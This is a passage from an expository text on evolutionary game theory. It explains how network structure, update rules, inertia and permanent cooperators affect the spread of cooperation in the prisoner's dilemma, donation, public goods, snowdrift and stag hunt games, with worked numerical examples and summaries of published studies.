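A defector on a straight border earns 3T and switches to cooperation if its cooperating neighbours' payoff of 6 is higher, so cooperators advance there if T is below 2. A defector at a corner earns 5T, which is more than the highest cooperator payoff of 9 if T is above 1.8, so defectors advance at corners above that value. When T is between 1.8 and 2, cooperators therefore advance along straight borders while defectors advance at corners. If players don't play against themselves, the same comparison gives a range from 1.6 to 1.67, in which *Spatial Games* (Nowak, 2006) reports about 30% cooperators.

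Cooperators have to start in a group to survive. If players don't play against themselves, a lone cooperator earns nothing and disappears at once. In a block of four, each cooperator earns 3 from the others, while the defectors around the block earn at most 2T, so the block grows if T is below 1.5.

In the donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, a straight border between cooperators and defectors doesn't move. With eight neighbours and no self-play, border cooperators earn 7 and border defectors earn 9, so the defectors don't switch. The cooperators don't switch either, because each has a neighbour inside the cooperating block who earns 16. Cooperators would advance only if the benefit were more than four times the cost. A lone defector among cooperators earns 24, and all eight of its neighbours copy it. After that, defection stops spreading because no defector earns more than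 15, which is less than the 16 earned by a cooperator surrounded by cooperators.

### The dispute over timing

That last example depends on all eight neighbours switching at the same moment. Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), objected that people and animals rarely act in step. They repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations, which starts with a single defector in the middle of a 99 by 99 grid of cooperators. Both strategies remained in an intricate mixture after 217 rounds when everyone updated at once, but when players updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred rounds' worth of updates.

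Defection can spread differently depending on whether neighbours update together or one at a time. If T is 1.9 and players also play against themselves, the lone defector earns 15.2. If its eight neighbours all copy it at once, the best-placed of them then has only five cooperating neighbours and earns 9.5, slightly more than the 9 that a cooperator inside a block earns. If just one neighbour switches, it still has seven cooperating neighbours and earns 13.3, so the cooperators around it are likely to copy it in turn. Nowak similarly argues that random timing breaks up straight borders, where cooperators do well, and that irregular borders favour defectors.

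Huberman and Glance also had players update one at a time but respond to out-of-date payoffs. More cooperation survived, and longer delays increased it further.

Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 with simulations that varied the timing of copying and the role of chance in it. A strategy's probability of taking a square is proportional to the sum of Aᵐ over the nearby players who use it, where A is a player's payoff. If m is very large, the highest earner's strategy always takes the square. If m is 1, each strategy's chance is proportional to its users' total payoff, and if m is 0, payoffs don't matter.

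According to Nowak and Sigmund's summary, Huberman and Glance were right about imitate-the-best at high values of T, where cooperators survive only if everyone updates at once. At other values, cooperators survive under either timing. When m is 1, they even survive over a wider range of T if players update one at a time, although the range is small in both cases. The steady 32% therefore depended on simultaneous updating, though cooperation can survive without it.

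In some of the same simulations, cooperators died out even though they consistently earned more on average than defectors. This happened because the few defectors next to cooperators earned the most, and players could copy only their neighbours.

### Thresholds for larger networks

Simulations on a grid don't show how much benefit cooperation needs in general. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) worked this out for large networks in which every player has k neighbours, plays the donation game with each of them and adds up the payoffs. They assumed weak selection and counted an update rule as favouring cooperation if, in a population of N players, a lone cooperator's fixation probability is above the chance level of 1/N and a lone defector's is below it.

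They compared the death-birth and IM rules with a third, birth-death, which reverses the order of events. We pick a player with probability proportional to its success, and one of its neighbours, chosen at random, adopts its strategy. The table adds pairwise comparison, whose result follows from a general formula by Lin and colleagues. The last two columns apply the thresholds to a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1.

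| Update rule | Favours cooperation if | Ring (k = 2) | Square lattice (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | b/c > k | yes | no |
| IM | b/c > k + 2 | no | no |
| Birth-death | never | no | no |
| Pairwise comparison | never | no | no |

With these payoffs, only the death-birth rule on a ring favours cooperation. On a square lattice where each player has four neighbours, the benefit would have to be more than 4 for the death-birth rule to favour cooperation, and more than 6 for the imitation rule to do so.

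Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the thresholds in simulations of 100 and 500 players, with a million runs for each setting. The networks included rings, lattices and random networks, and players had between 2 and 10 neighbours on average. The results fitted the thresholds well, but in populations of this size cooperation needed a slightly higher benefit than the formulas predict. The gap was smaller with 500 players than with 100.

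### Competing for a vacated place

The ring shows why the rules differ. Suppose a long row of cooperators meets a long row of defectors. C₁ and D₁ are the cooperator and defector at the border, and C₂ and D₂ are the players directly behind them.

| | C₂ | C₁ | D₁ | D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 2b − 2c | b − 2c | b | 0 |
| With b = 3 and c = 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Under pairwise comparison, the border can move only when C₁ and D₁ compare payoffs. C₁ gets b from C₂ and D₁ gets b from C₁, so the benefits cancel and C₁ is behind by the 2c it loses by helping its two neighbours. Raising b doesn't change this. Birth-death has the same problem, because the border moves only when C₁ or D₁ replaces the other, and D₁ has the higher payoff.

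Under the death-birth rule, C₁ and D₁ never compete. If D₁ gives up its strategy, its neighbours C₁ and D₂ compete for the place, with payoffs of 1 and 0. If C₁ gives up its strategy, C₂ and D₁ compete, with payoffs of 4 and 3. The cooperator's payoff is higher by 1 in both cases, and by b − 2c in general. C₁'s help no longer gives D₁ an advantage, because C₂ gets the same help. The row of cooperators therefore tends to grow if b/c is above 2.

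The IM rule brings back the harmful comparison by including the player's own payoff. Under weak selection, a candidate is more likely than chance to be copied if its payoff is above the candidates' average. When D₁ updates, the payoffs are 3 for itself, 1 for C₁ and 0 for D₂, so C₁ is below the average of 1.33. When C₁ updates, the payoffs are 1 for itself, 4 for C₂ and 3 for D₁, so D₁ is above the average of 2.67. Defectors gain in both cases. If the benefit were 5, C₁ would be above the average in the first case and D₁ below it in the second, so cooperators would gain. Cooperators have the advantage when b/c is above 4, which is k + 2.

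When players have more neighbours, the borders between cooperators and defectors are less regular, so Ohtsuki and colleagues used an approximation that tracks how often neighbours share a strategy but ignores larger patterns. Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for a vacated place next to them both. Each has k − 1 other neighbours, and under weak selection the cooperator has, on average, exactly one more cooperator among them, because strategies spread by local copying. Any help from the player who vacated the place went to both competitors equally. The extra cooperator adds b to the cooperator's payoff and helping k neighbours subtracts kc, so the cooperator has the higher average payoff if b is more than kc.

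When a cooperator competes directly with a neighbouring defector, it has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has. But the defector also receives the cooperator's help and gives none back, which cancels that advantage. The cooperator's payoff is therefore lower by kc, the total it gives up to help its k neighbours.

So assortment alone doesn't guarantee that cooperation spreads, even when cooperators earn more on average than defectors. Suppose that half the players on a square lattice cooperate and that the benefit is 3.5. By the same approximation, two thirds of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with one third of a defector's, so cooperators earn 5.33 on average and defectors 4.67. Cooperation would spread if players copied people from anywhere in the population. Under the death-birth rule, it tends to decline because b/c is 3.5 and the threshold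 is 4.

Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that b/c > k resembles Hamilton's rule, rb > c, with 1/k in place of relatedness, r. They note that the fewer neighbours an individual has, the more strongly its fate is tied to theirs.

### Stronger selection

The thresholds apply when payoffs have little effect on who is copied. On a ring, we can also calculate the fixation probability when payoffs matter more, because the cooperators descended from one player always form a single unbroken block. As in a well-mixed population, the probability then depends on how likely the block is to shrink rather than grow at each size. The table gives the results for 100 players under the death-birth rule, with success equal to exp(wπ), a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1.

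| Selection strength w | Chance that one cooperator takes over | Chance that one defector takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 7.0% | 0.0007% |
| 1 | 7.6% | practically zero |
| 3 | 0.2% | practically zero |

When w is 0.1, a cooperator on the ring is seven times as likely to take over as it would be by chance alone. In the well-mixed population of 100 described earlier, with pairwise comparison and the same w, its probability of taking over is 0.0004%.

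Very strong selection makes it hard for cooperation to start. Helping two defectors leaves a lone cooperator with a payoff of −2, while the defectors it competes with for a neighbouring place get 0. When w is 3, the cooperator wins such a contest only about once in 400 attempts. But a block of three or more cooperators tends to grow, and more reliably as selection gets stronger, so defectors can't take over either. A lone defector does well at first, but once three defectors are in a row, the middle one earns nothing, and cooperators usually win any place that a defector on the edge gives up.

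Strong selection has less predictable effects on a grid because the borders between cooperators and defectors have corners. In Nowak and May's simulations, where each player copies the highest earner in its neighbourhood, small changes in T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, could turn a mostly cooperative grid into a mostly defecting one.

### Uneven and overlapping networks

In real social networks, a few people have far more contacts than the rest. In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated networks with such hubs, in which each player compared itself with one random neighbour and updated its strategy by a form of proportional imitation. Cooperation became the most common strategy over almost the whole range of prisoner's dilemmas they tried. It usually did much worse in networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

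Suppose two hubs each have 20 neighbours, half of whom cooperate. In a donation game where a cooperator gives up 1 point per neighbour and each neighbour gets 3, a hub that cooperates gets 30 points and gives up 20, for a total of 10, while a hub that defects keeps all 30. Players with only four neighbours, two of them cooperators, earn 2 by cooperating or 6 by defecting. Both hubs earn more than that, so their neighbours may copy them. If all of them do, the cooperating hub's payoff rises to 40 and the defecting hub's falls to 0. If the two hubs are connected, the defecting one may then copy the cooperating one.

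This mechanism requires that payoffs strongly affect whom players copy, and that players add up their payoffs over all their contacts. If players compared their average payoff per contact, the cooperating hub would earn at most 2 per contact, no more than a player with four cooperating neighbours. Hubs also don't seem to help under weak selection, when payoffs have only a small effect on copying. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that their death-birth threshold, with k as the average number of neighbours, also worked fairly well on networks with hubs. If anything, cooperation there needed a benefit further above the threshold than on regular networks.

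People also belong to more than one network, and not all of their interactions are dilemmas. In *Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks*, Masuda (2026) analyses players who face a prisoner's dilemma in one network and choose between two opinions in another. One opinion has a built-in advantage, but holding it does not harm anyone else. Under several update rules, connecting the two networks often raised the chance that cooperation would take over.

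### The snowdrift game

Neighbourhoods can also harm cooperation. In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found that spatial structure often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game, where it survives even in a well-mixed population. Each player in this game does best by doing the opposite of a neighbour, so cooperators have less reason to form the compact blocks that protect them in the prisoner's dilemma. In EvoLudo, Hauert's online collection of simulations, they form small, thin clusters with long borders, so many defectors can benefit from them.

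In one EvoLudo simulation, players cooperate with some probability rather than always or never, and they all update their strategies at the same time. Cooperation averages about 10% on a grid, while the same payoffs would sustain 30% in a well-mixed population. But if players update one at a time, cooperation is higher on the grid than in a well-mixed population.

The update rule can also reverse the effect. In a version of the earlier snowdrift example, shovelling alone reduces a driver's payoff by 2.5 instead of 1, and getting through is still worth 3. Two drivers who both shovel then get 1.75 each, one who shovels alone gets 0.5, and one who waits while the other shovels gets 3. In a well-mixed population where a share x shovel, the average payoff from shovelling minus the average payoff from waiting is 0.5 − 1.75x, so the share who shovel settles at 29%.

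The equations of Ohtsuki and colleagues also cover this game. On a square lattice, under the death-birth rule and weak selection, the share of shovellers rises or falls with the sign of

5R + 11S − T − 15P + 10(R − S − T + P)x,

where shovelling counts as cooperation, so R is 1.75, S is 0.5, T is 3 and P is 0. The expression then equals 11.25 − 17.5x, so the population settles at about 64%, more than twice the well-mixed level. Hauert and Doebeli's finding is therefore a warning against assuming that neighbourhoods always help, but not evidence that they always harm cooperation in this game.

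### Learning from several groups

Lin and colleagues derived thresholds for a model in which each player belongs to the same number of equal-sized groups, plays a public goods game in each and averages the payoffs. When players update, they look at other members of one or more of their groups and copy one of them, choosing each with a probability proportional to that member's success.

The table applies their formula to players who belong to six groups of four. In groups of this size, contributing is a dilemma only if the multiplier is below 4.

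| Whom a player consults | Multiplier above which selection favours cooperation |
|---|---|
| One person in each of two groups | 3.37 |
| Every other member of all six groups | 3.43 |
| Two people in each of two groups | 3.55 |
| Three people in one group | 4 |

Cooperation spreads more easily when players consult two people in different groups than when they consult all 18 co-members. Lin and colleagues attribute this to information diversity, which they define as the probability that two of the people a player consults come from different groups. They prove that, in their model, greater information diversity always makes cooperation easier, both in the public goods game and in other games.

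This happens for much the same reason as in the contest for a vacated place. Members of one group receive the same share of its pot, so comparing them mainly shows that defectors saved the cost of contributing. Comparing players from different groups can also show that people do better where more members contribute. Pairwise comparison is particularly unfavourable to cooperation because a player always shares a group with the one person it consults. Its threshold is therefore also 4, so it never favours cooperation while contributing is a dilemma.

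Even with the best rule in the table, selection favours contributing only if a contributor gets back at least 84% of each token. In the earlier public goods game, with a multiplier of 1.6, a contributor got back only 40%.

### When imitation rules compete

Everyone in these models follows the same imitation rule, but people may also learn whom to imitate. In *When groups attract*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) let three imitation rules compete in populations where players belong to several groups. Under each rule, a player first picks one of its groups and then a member of that group to copy.

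- Under the individual-based rule, it picks a group at random and favours the group's more successful members.
- Under the group-based rule, it favours groups with a higher average payoff and then picks any member at random.
- Under the combined rule, it favours both successful groups and successful members.

Within a group, defectors earn more than contributors, but groups with more contributors have higher average payoffs. The group-based rule responds only to the difference between groups. The researchers derived approximate thresholds for large populations in which everyone uses the same rule and no two groups share more than one member. If everyone belongs to two groups of four, selection favours contributing when the multiplier is above 1.6 under the group-based rule, 3.08 under the combined rule and 4 under the individual-based rule. Under the best rule that Lin and colleagues studied,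 the threshold for the same groups is about 2.3.

Players who follow the group-based rule pass up the chance to copy the highest earners, so the rule might die out. To test this, the model lets players copy a role model's imitation rule as well as its behaviour, and occasionally try a random combination of the two. Cooperators came to use the group-based rule more than either alternative, while defectors generally used it least. This pattern held in all 24 real networks studied, including networks of political collaborations, email contacts and co-authors.

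In this model, cooperation and the group-based rule support each other. A cooperator who learns from successful groups tends to copy members of cooperative groups and so keeps cooperating, while one who learns from successful individuals is more likely to copy a defector. Over time, the remaining cooperators are therefore more likely to be those who use the group-based rule.

The effect can be small. In a network of historians who had published together, cooperators who used the group-based rule made up 15.1% of the simulated population, compared with 12.8% and 12.7% for those using the other two rules. In total, cooperators made up about 41% of the population.

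The group-based rule also works only when there are several groups to compare. If the whole population forms a single group, the rule amounts to copying someone at random, while the other two rules favour defectors, so defection prevails. Connecting separate groups through a shared member can reverse this, because that member can see which group does better and carry its behaviour to the others. In simulations with many groups connected this way, cooperation was most common when each group had about seven members.

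Competition between rules doesn't reliably select the one that helps cooperation most. Wang and colleagues calculated the outcome for 16,469 artificial networks of 100 players. Where the group-based rule was the most common of the three, its lead was usually small. In other networks its share fell well below a third, and cooperation tended to be rarer there too.

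## Whether players should hold on to their own strategy

The death-birth rule helps cooperation more than the other rules Ohtsuki and colleagues compared, but it requires players to give up their strategy before they choose a new one. Most people are more attached to what they already do. Players can hold on to a strategy by revising it less often, by giving their own payoff more weight in each revision, or by never revising it.

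### Revising less often

Suppose that learners in a large well-mixed population skip three out of four chances to revise, whatever their strategy. Switches in both directions become a quarter as frequent, so the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = ¼ x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D).

The population passes through the same states as before, but more slowly. In the earlier example, cooperation fell from 90% to 6% in 5 units of time, and the same fall would now take 20. Fixation probabilities in a finite population also stay the same, as do the thresholds for networks where players update one at a time, because a skipped revision leaves the population unchanged.

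Holding on to a strategy does matter if cooperators do it more than defectors. Under pairwise comparison in the donation game, a cooperator who looks at a defector is e^w times as likely to switch as a defector who looks at a cooperator. Cooperation therefore spreads if cooperators revise less than e^(−w) times as often as defectors. When w is 0.1, e^(−w) is 0.905, so cooperators can make up for their lower payoffs by skipping one revision in ten while defectors skip none. When w is 1, cooperators have to skip almost two in three.

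### Standing still to coordinate

Equal inertia can also help players who would otherwise keep switching at the same time. In the stag hunt, suppose Ann hunts stag while Ben hunts hare. Each then switches to the best response to what the other just did, so Ann hunts hare and Ben hunts stag. They switch again after every round and never hunt the same animal. Each earns 3 in one round and 0 in the next, although both could earn 3 every round by hunting hare.

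Now suppose that each player keeps the old action with probability 1/2. Until their actions match, each round has a 1/2 chance that exactly one of them switches, which makes the actions match from then on. This takes two rounds on average, or 5.6 if the probability of keeping the old action is 1/10 or 9/10. The equilibrium they reach depends on chance. Both end up hunting stag if only the player who last hunted hare switches, and hare if only the other player does.

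Peyton Young proved in 2004 that best response with inertia eventually reaches an equilibrium in every weakly acyclic game, as Johnston, Savery and colleagues describe in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023). In such a game, players who start from any combination of actions can reach an equilibrium by switching to best responses one at a time. Inertia makes these one-at-a-time switches possible because there is always some chance that all players but one keep their current actions. According to *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024), weakly acyclic games are the largest class in which a closely related rule is sure to reach an equilibrium.

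Johnston and colleagues prove that weakly acyclic games are also common. They consider games in which players are never indifferent between two actions and there is at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises. When there are many players with few actions each, almost all such games are weakly acyclic, and the share of exceptions shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. Their result doesn't cover how long players need to reach an equilibrium.

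Players can reach an equilibrium without cooperating. In the donation game, best responders end up defecting with or without inertia. Huberman and Glance found that cooperation on a grid can even suffer when players update their strategies at different times.

### Giving one's own payoff more weight

The 2023 model by Wang and colleagues covers the death-birth, IM and pairwise comparison rules in one formula, so we can vary the own-payoff weight θ separately from the number of neighbours s that a player consults. They analysed the donation game under weak selection, in a network of N players with d neighbours each. Selection favours cooperation if b/c exceeds

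[2θ(N − 1) + ad(N − 2)] / [a(N − 2d) − 2θ], where a = (1 − θ)(s − 1) / (s(d − 1)).

If the denominator is negative, selection does not favour cooperation, however large the benefit is. The table applies the formula to 100 players with six neighbours each.

| Own-payoff weight θ | Critical b/c when players consult two neighbours | Critical b/c when players consult all six |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
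| 0.1 | 9.4 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 37.8 | 23.4 |
| 0.9 | never | never |

When θ is 0, the formula simplifies to d(N − 2)/(N − 2d), and consulting more than two neighbours makes no difference. In a very large network, the formula gives d, the death-birth threshold. As θ increases, cooperation needs a larger benefit, and consulting more neighbours only partly makes up for it.

As on the ring, this happens because cooperators are behind when they compete directly with a neighbouring defector, and can get ahead only against defectors two steps away. When a player weighs its own payoff against its neighbours', it adds a direct contest, and these contests count for more as θ increases. Consulting more neighbours reduces the damage because it adds contests between players two steps apart, but when θ is 0 there are no direct contests to offset.

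As θ approaches 1, players rely almost entirely on their own payoff, and the formula gives 1 − N, or −99 with 100 players. This is the same value as in a well-mixed population, so the network no longer helps cooperators. In a well-mixed population, the defectors' advantage is c + b/(N − 1), which disappears only if b is below −99c. A "cooperator" would then give up 1 unit of payoff to do someone else more than 99 units of harm.

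Wang, Zhu and Szolnoki (2023), in *The conflict between self-interaction and updating passivity in the evolution of cooperation*, give a simpler threshold for large networks where players consult all their neighbours:

b/c > d(1 + θ)/(1 − θ).

On a ring with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, selection favours cooperation only if θ is below 1/5. On a square lattice with four neighbours, the critical benefit rises from 6 under the IM rule, where θ is 1/5, to 12 if θ is 1/2.

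They also considered players who play partly against their own strategy, as in one version of Nowak and May's grid. This makes sense in biology if an individual's offspring live in the same place and behave as it does. Playing against oneself helps cooperators because they receive some of their own help. If a player's own strategy has a weight of 1/5 both in the games and in the revisions, the critical benefit on the square lattice falls from 6 to 3.

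All these calculations assume that everyone has the same θ, so they show how a shared habit affects cooperation, but not that an individual would gain by ignoring its own payoff.

### The reversal in public goods games

Wang and colleagues found that in some public goods games, selection favours cooperation more easily when players give more weight to their own payoff. In their version, each player hosts a game with all its neighbours and joins the games its neighbours host, so a player with d neighbours plays in d + 1 groups of d + 1 players.

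In the donation game, a cooperator helps only its neighbours. In the public goods game, it also helps players two steps away, because they belong to the group hosted by the neighbour between them. A cooperator needs to outdo these players, so helping them makes contests at a distance less favourable to it. The size of this effect depends on clustering, the share of pairs of a player's neighbours who are also neighbours. In a large network where players have six neighbours and θ is 0, selection favours contributing if the multiplier is above 5.4 without clustering, or above 4.5 with a clustering of 0.4, as on a triangular lattice.

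The effect of θ reverses if clustering is below

(d² + d + 2 − 2N) / ((N − 1)(d − 1)).

Wang and colleagues explain that groups of cooperators in such networks are easy to exploit, so cooperators do better if they keep their strategy more often. But clustering can't be negative, so the reversal requires a small, dense network in which 2N is less than d² + d + 2. With 100 players and six neighbours each, the critical clustering value is −0.32, so the reversal can't happen. With 15 neighbours each, the value is 0.03, and if that network has no clustering, the critical multiplier falls from 19.5 when θ is 0 to 18.9 as θ approaches 1.

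Both multipliers are larger than the group size of 16, so a contributor gets back more than one token for each token contributed, and the game is no longer a social dilemma. The formulas imply the same wherever the reversal occurs. As θ approaches 1, the critical multiplier approaches (d + 1)(N − 1)/(N − d − 1), which is always above the group size, and in a reversed case every smaller θ requires a higher multiplier. So in this model, putting more weight on one's own payoff never helps cooperation as long as the game is a social dilemma.

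### Models in which persistence helps

A player may also favour its own strategy regardless of how much it has earned. Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection*, multiply the success of a player's own strategy by a fixed factor, with a larger factor meaning more inertia. On a large square lattice with groups of five, the critical multiplier is 3.57 when the factor is 0 and 3.95 when it is 1. As the factor grows, the critical multiplier approaches 5, the value at which contributing is no longer a dilemma.

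Wang and Szolnoki attribute the harm to slower clustering. In their simulations on a 100 by 100 grid, players with strong inertia were still scattered in small islands after 100 rounds' worth of updates, so defectors could easily find cooperators to exploit. But slowness can't be the whole reason, because skipping revisions at random also slows clustering and leaves the threshold unchanged. Wang and Szolnoki also show that inertia has no effect on the threshold under pairwise comparison, where all contests are already direct. The growing share of direct contests accounts for both results.

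In other models, by contrast, players cooperate more when they hold on to their strategies. *Persistence paves the way for cooperation in evolutionary games* (2017) simulated players who kept each choice for a set time, and this promoted cooperation whatever the network. When players differed in how long they kept their choices, the more persistent ones were more inclined to cooperate. *Behavior inertia of individuals promotes cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2020) describes players who become less willing to revise a strategy the longer they have held it, which also increased cooperation.

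These models differ from Wang and Szolnoki's in at least two ways: the strength of selection and what a player's inertia depends on. Wang and Szolnoki point out that earlier work on inertia assumed strong selection, under which their own formulas don't apply. In the 2020 model, inertia depends on how long the player has kept its strategy, and if cooperators keep theirs longer than defectors on average, the rule is no longer neutral between the two. As the calculation for skipped revisions showed, even a small difference of this kind can outweigh defectors' higher payoffs when selection is weak. The same may be true of rules under which only dissatisfied players revise, which also promoted cooperation in simulations on a grid in *Win-stay-lose-learn promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2012). Because these are simulation results without a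 general formula, it is hard to say how much each assumption contributes.

### When highly connected players hold on

Inertia can also help cooperation under weak selection if some players have more of it than others. In *Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation* (Meng, Cornelius and colleagues, 2023), players follow the death-birth rule but revise at different rates. The networks had about 100 players with an average of six neighbours. When everyone revised at the same rate, the critical b/c was higher on networks with hubs than on the others. When each player's rate was inversely proportional to its number of neighbours, the order reversed, and the critical b/c on networks with hubs fell below 6. When hubs revised faster than everyone else, cooperation on these networks was even harder than with equal rates.

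Suppose two hubs are connected, and each also has ten neighbours connected only to it. Under the death-birth rule, these neighbours always copy their hub when they revise. The table shows how likely a given neighbour is to do so before the hub next revises.

| How often a hub revises | Chance that a given neighbour copies it first |
|---|---|
| 1/11 as often as its neighbours | 92% |
| As often as its neighbours | 50% |
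| 11 times as often as its neighbours | 8% |

A slow hub therefore ends up surrounded by players with its own strategy. If it cooperates, they help it, and the other hub is more likely to copy it. A defecting hub is equally slow to change, but its neighbours soon stop helping anyone. Slow hubs thus increase assortment. When all players update at the same rate, a cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector it competes with to be copied. Meng and colleagues found that this difference is larger with slow hubs.

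*Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (Wang, 2026) extends the 2023 model by giving each player its own weight θ. On networks with hubs, cooperation needed a smaller benefit if the players with the most neighbours also relied most on their own payoff, except when the average weight was low. On networks where everyone had the same number of neighbours, it made no difference who had the larger weights.

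This need not contradict the finding that own-payoff weight harms cooperation, because θ has two effects. A higher θ increases the share of direct contests and makes a player change strategy less often. Under weak selection, a player keeps its strategy with a probability of about θ, so a hub with a weight of 0.9 gives up its strategy about a tenth as often as one with a weight of 0. This probably explains why Wang also found that, when the less connected players relied heavily on their own payoffs, increasing the hubs' weight first made cooperation harder and then easier. At a moderate weight, hubs still change often and also compete directly with their neighbours, whereas at a weight near 1 they hardly change.

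Wang also let the weight depend on a player's current strategy. Selection then favours cooperators if they have the larger weight, and the payoffs hardly matter when selection is weak.

Wang tested the model on one day of activity in February 2025 on GitHub, a platform where programmers work on shared code. The network linked 464,853 developers who had worked together in the week before, and the 5% with the most links counted as hubs. Cooperation meant working on other people's projects. Wang estimated each developer's θ from how consistently they behaved across projects and how often they rejected outsiders' proposed changes. The table gives the average cooperation rate among hubs' collaborators.

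| | Hubs with a low estimated θ | Hubs with a high estimated θ |
|---|---|---|
| Hub did not look at collaborators' work that day | 0.327 | 0.375 |
| Hub looked at collaborators' work | 0.444 | 0.544 |

The link with θ remained when Wang compared hubs with similar numbers of contacts and levels of activity. But rejecting proposals and behaving consistently are different from giving weight to one's own payoff, and may be signs of an experienced maintainer, whose projects attract active contributors. The data also don't include payoffs, so they can't show that anyone imitated success.

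### Players who never change

Some people cooperate whatever happens to them. Theorists call these players zealots. They influence others because other players can copy their strategy, while they never copy anyone else's.

We can calculate their effect in the donation game with a cost of 1. Suppose a large well-mixed population contains y fixed cooperators for each ordinary player, and that a share x of the ordinary players cooperate. Ordinary players use pairwise comparison with anyone in the population. A defector is likely to look at a cooperator in proportion to x + y, while a cooperator is likely to look at an ordinary cooperator or a defector, and only the defectors, in proportion to 1 − x, can change its mind. Since a cooperator who looks at a defector is e^w times as likely to switch as the reverse, the share of cooperators changes in proportion to

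(1 − x)[x + y − xe^w].

It settles at x = y/(e^w − 1), or at full cooperation if this is 1 or more.

| Fixed cooperators per 100 ordinary players | Ordinary players who cooperate, w = 0.01 | w = 0.1 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 9.5% | 0.6% |
| 5 | all | 48% | 2.9% |
| 20 | all | all | 12% |

The result depends on how strongly players respond to the cost. The benefit b doesn't appear in it, because cooperators and defectors receive equal help in a well-mixed population.

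Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, derived a similar condition for a different prisoner's dilemma and update rule. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator gets T, and all other payoffs are 0. All ordinary players end up cooperating if T is at most 1 + y/w, where y is the number of fixed cooperators per ordinary player and w is Masuda's measure of selection strength. If T is 1.5, five fixed cooperators per hundred ordinary players are enough when w is 0.1, but fifty are needed when w is 1. Results were almost the same when the fixed cooperators ignored payoffs but cooperated in only 90% of their revisions.

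Masuda doesn't explain where fixed cooperators come from and notes that they would not evolve in this model. Their payoffs may differ from those of ordinary players, as is perhaps the case for people who volunteer for charities. Some people may also be equally stubborn about defecting. With five fixed cooperators per hundred ordinary players and a w of 0.1, adding five fixed defectors reduces the share of ordinary players who cooperate from 48% to 28%.

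*Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots* (2013) points out that a single permanent cooperator in a finite population guarantees that everyone eventually cooperates, if no one is a permanent defector. The permanent cooperator makes universal defection impossible, so universal cooperation is the only state the population cannot leave. Reaching it can take very long, however. With 100 players, one of them a permanent cooperator, pairwise comparison takes an average of about 320 revisions per player if payoffs have no effect, and roughly 70,000 if w is 0.1. If w is 1, the average has more than 40 digits.

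Fixed cooperators have different effects in other games. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, simulated 10,000 players who used pairwise comparison under fairly strong selection. In a stag hunt, almost no ordinary players cooperated when fewer than about 15% of the population were fixed cooperators, and all of them did above that share. The tipping point exists because each additional stag hunter makes hunting stag more attractive to the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, fixed cooperators had little effect.

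In the snowdrift game, players who always cooperated reduced cooperation among the others. In the earlier example, the population settles at 80% of drivers shoveling. If 50 out of 100 drivers always shovel and selection is strong, only about 30 of the other 50 (60%) will shovel too, so the total stays at about 80.

These differences depend on the update rule and the network as well as the game. With a birth-death rule, Cardillo and Masuda found a tipping point in all three games when about 30% of players were fixed cooperators. When players added up their payoffs on networks with hubs, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose sharply once more than a quarter of players were fixed.

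### Whether players evolve to respond more strongly to payoffs

Many of these results require weak selection, and it is unclear whether players would stay so insensitive to payoffs. Being insensitive is different from holding on to a strategy, because a player with a very low selection strength switches almost as if by tossing a coin.

*Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2025) models how selection strength evolves. In the short run, two players with fixed selection strengths play the same game many times. After each round, one player compares their payoff with what their other action would have earned and may switch, as in the noisy best response rule. In the long run, players with higher average payoffs have more offspring, who inherit their parents' selection strength with small changes.

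In the donation game with a cost of 1, each player ends up cooperating with probability 1/(1 + e^w), which depends on its own w but not on what the other player does. The table gives a player's average payoff when the benefit is 3.

| | Other player's w is 1 | Other player's w is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player's w is 1** | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| **Player's w is 3** | 0.76 | 0.09 |

A player always earns more with the higher w, but both earn less if both have it, so choosing how strongly to respond to payoffs is also a prisoner's dilemma. Couto and colleagues found that selection strength increases without limit in most prisoner's dilemmas, and that average payoffs fall as it does. The exceptions are games in which defecting against a cooperator gains very little. In these games, a player who sometimes cooperates can induce the other to cooperate more often, and can gain more from this than they lose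 by cooperating.

In many snowdrift games, selection strength stops increasing. In one example, two drivers get 1 each if both shovel and nothing if both wait. If only one shovels, the shoveller gets 0.1 and the other gets 1.5. When a driver with selection strength 5 faced one with strength 15, the less responsive driver earned 0.86 and the other 0.52. Because shovelling alone earns just 0.1 more than waiting, a less responsive driver who is shovelling alone and reconsiders stops with probability 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the more responsive one. Once both are waiting, the more responsive driver is also more likely to start shovelling again. Responding weakly therefore acts as a commitment to let the other driver do the work. In this game, selection strength settled at about 5.6.

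In stag hunts where hunting hare is risk-dominant, the population can split into players who act almost at random and players who respond closely to whatever their partner does. The random players sometimes hunt stag, their responsive partners follow, and both earn more than they would by always hunting hare.

So in the donation game, selection acts against the weak responses to payoffs that give fixed cooperators most of their influence. But Couto and colleagues assumed that players meet at random and learn only by considering their own alternatives. They left open how selection strength would evolve on a network, where imitation can help cooperators.

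## Staying after success and shifting after failure

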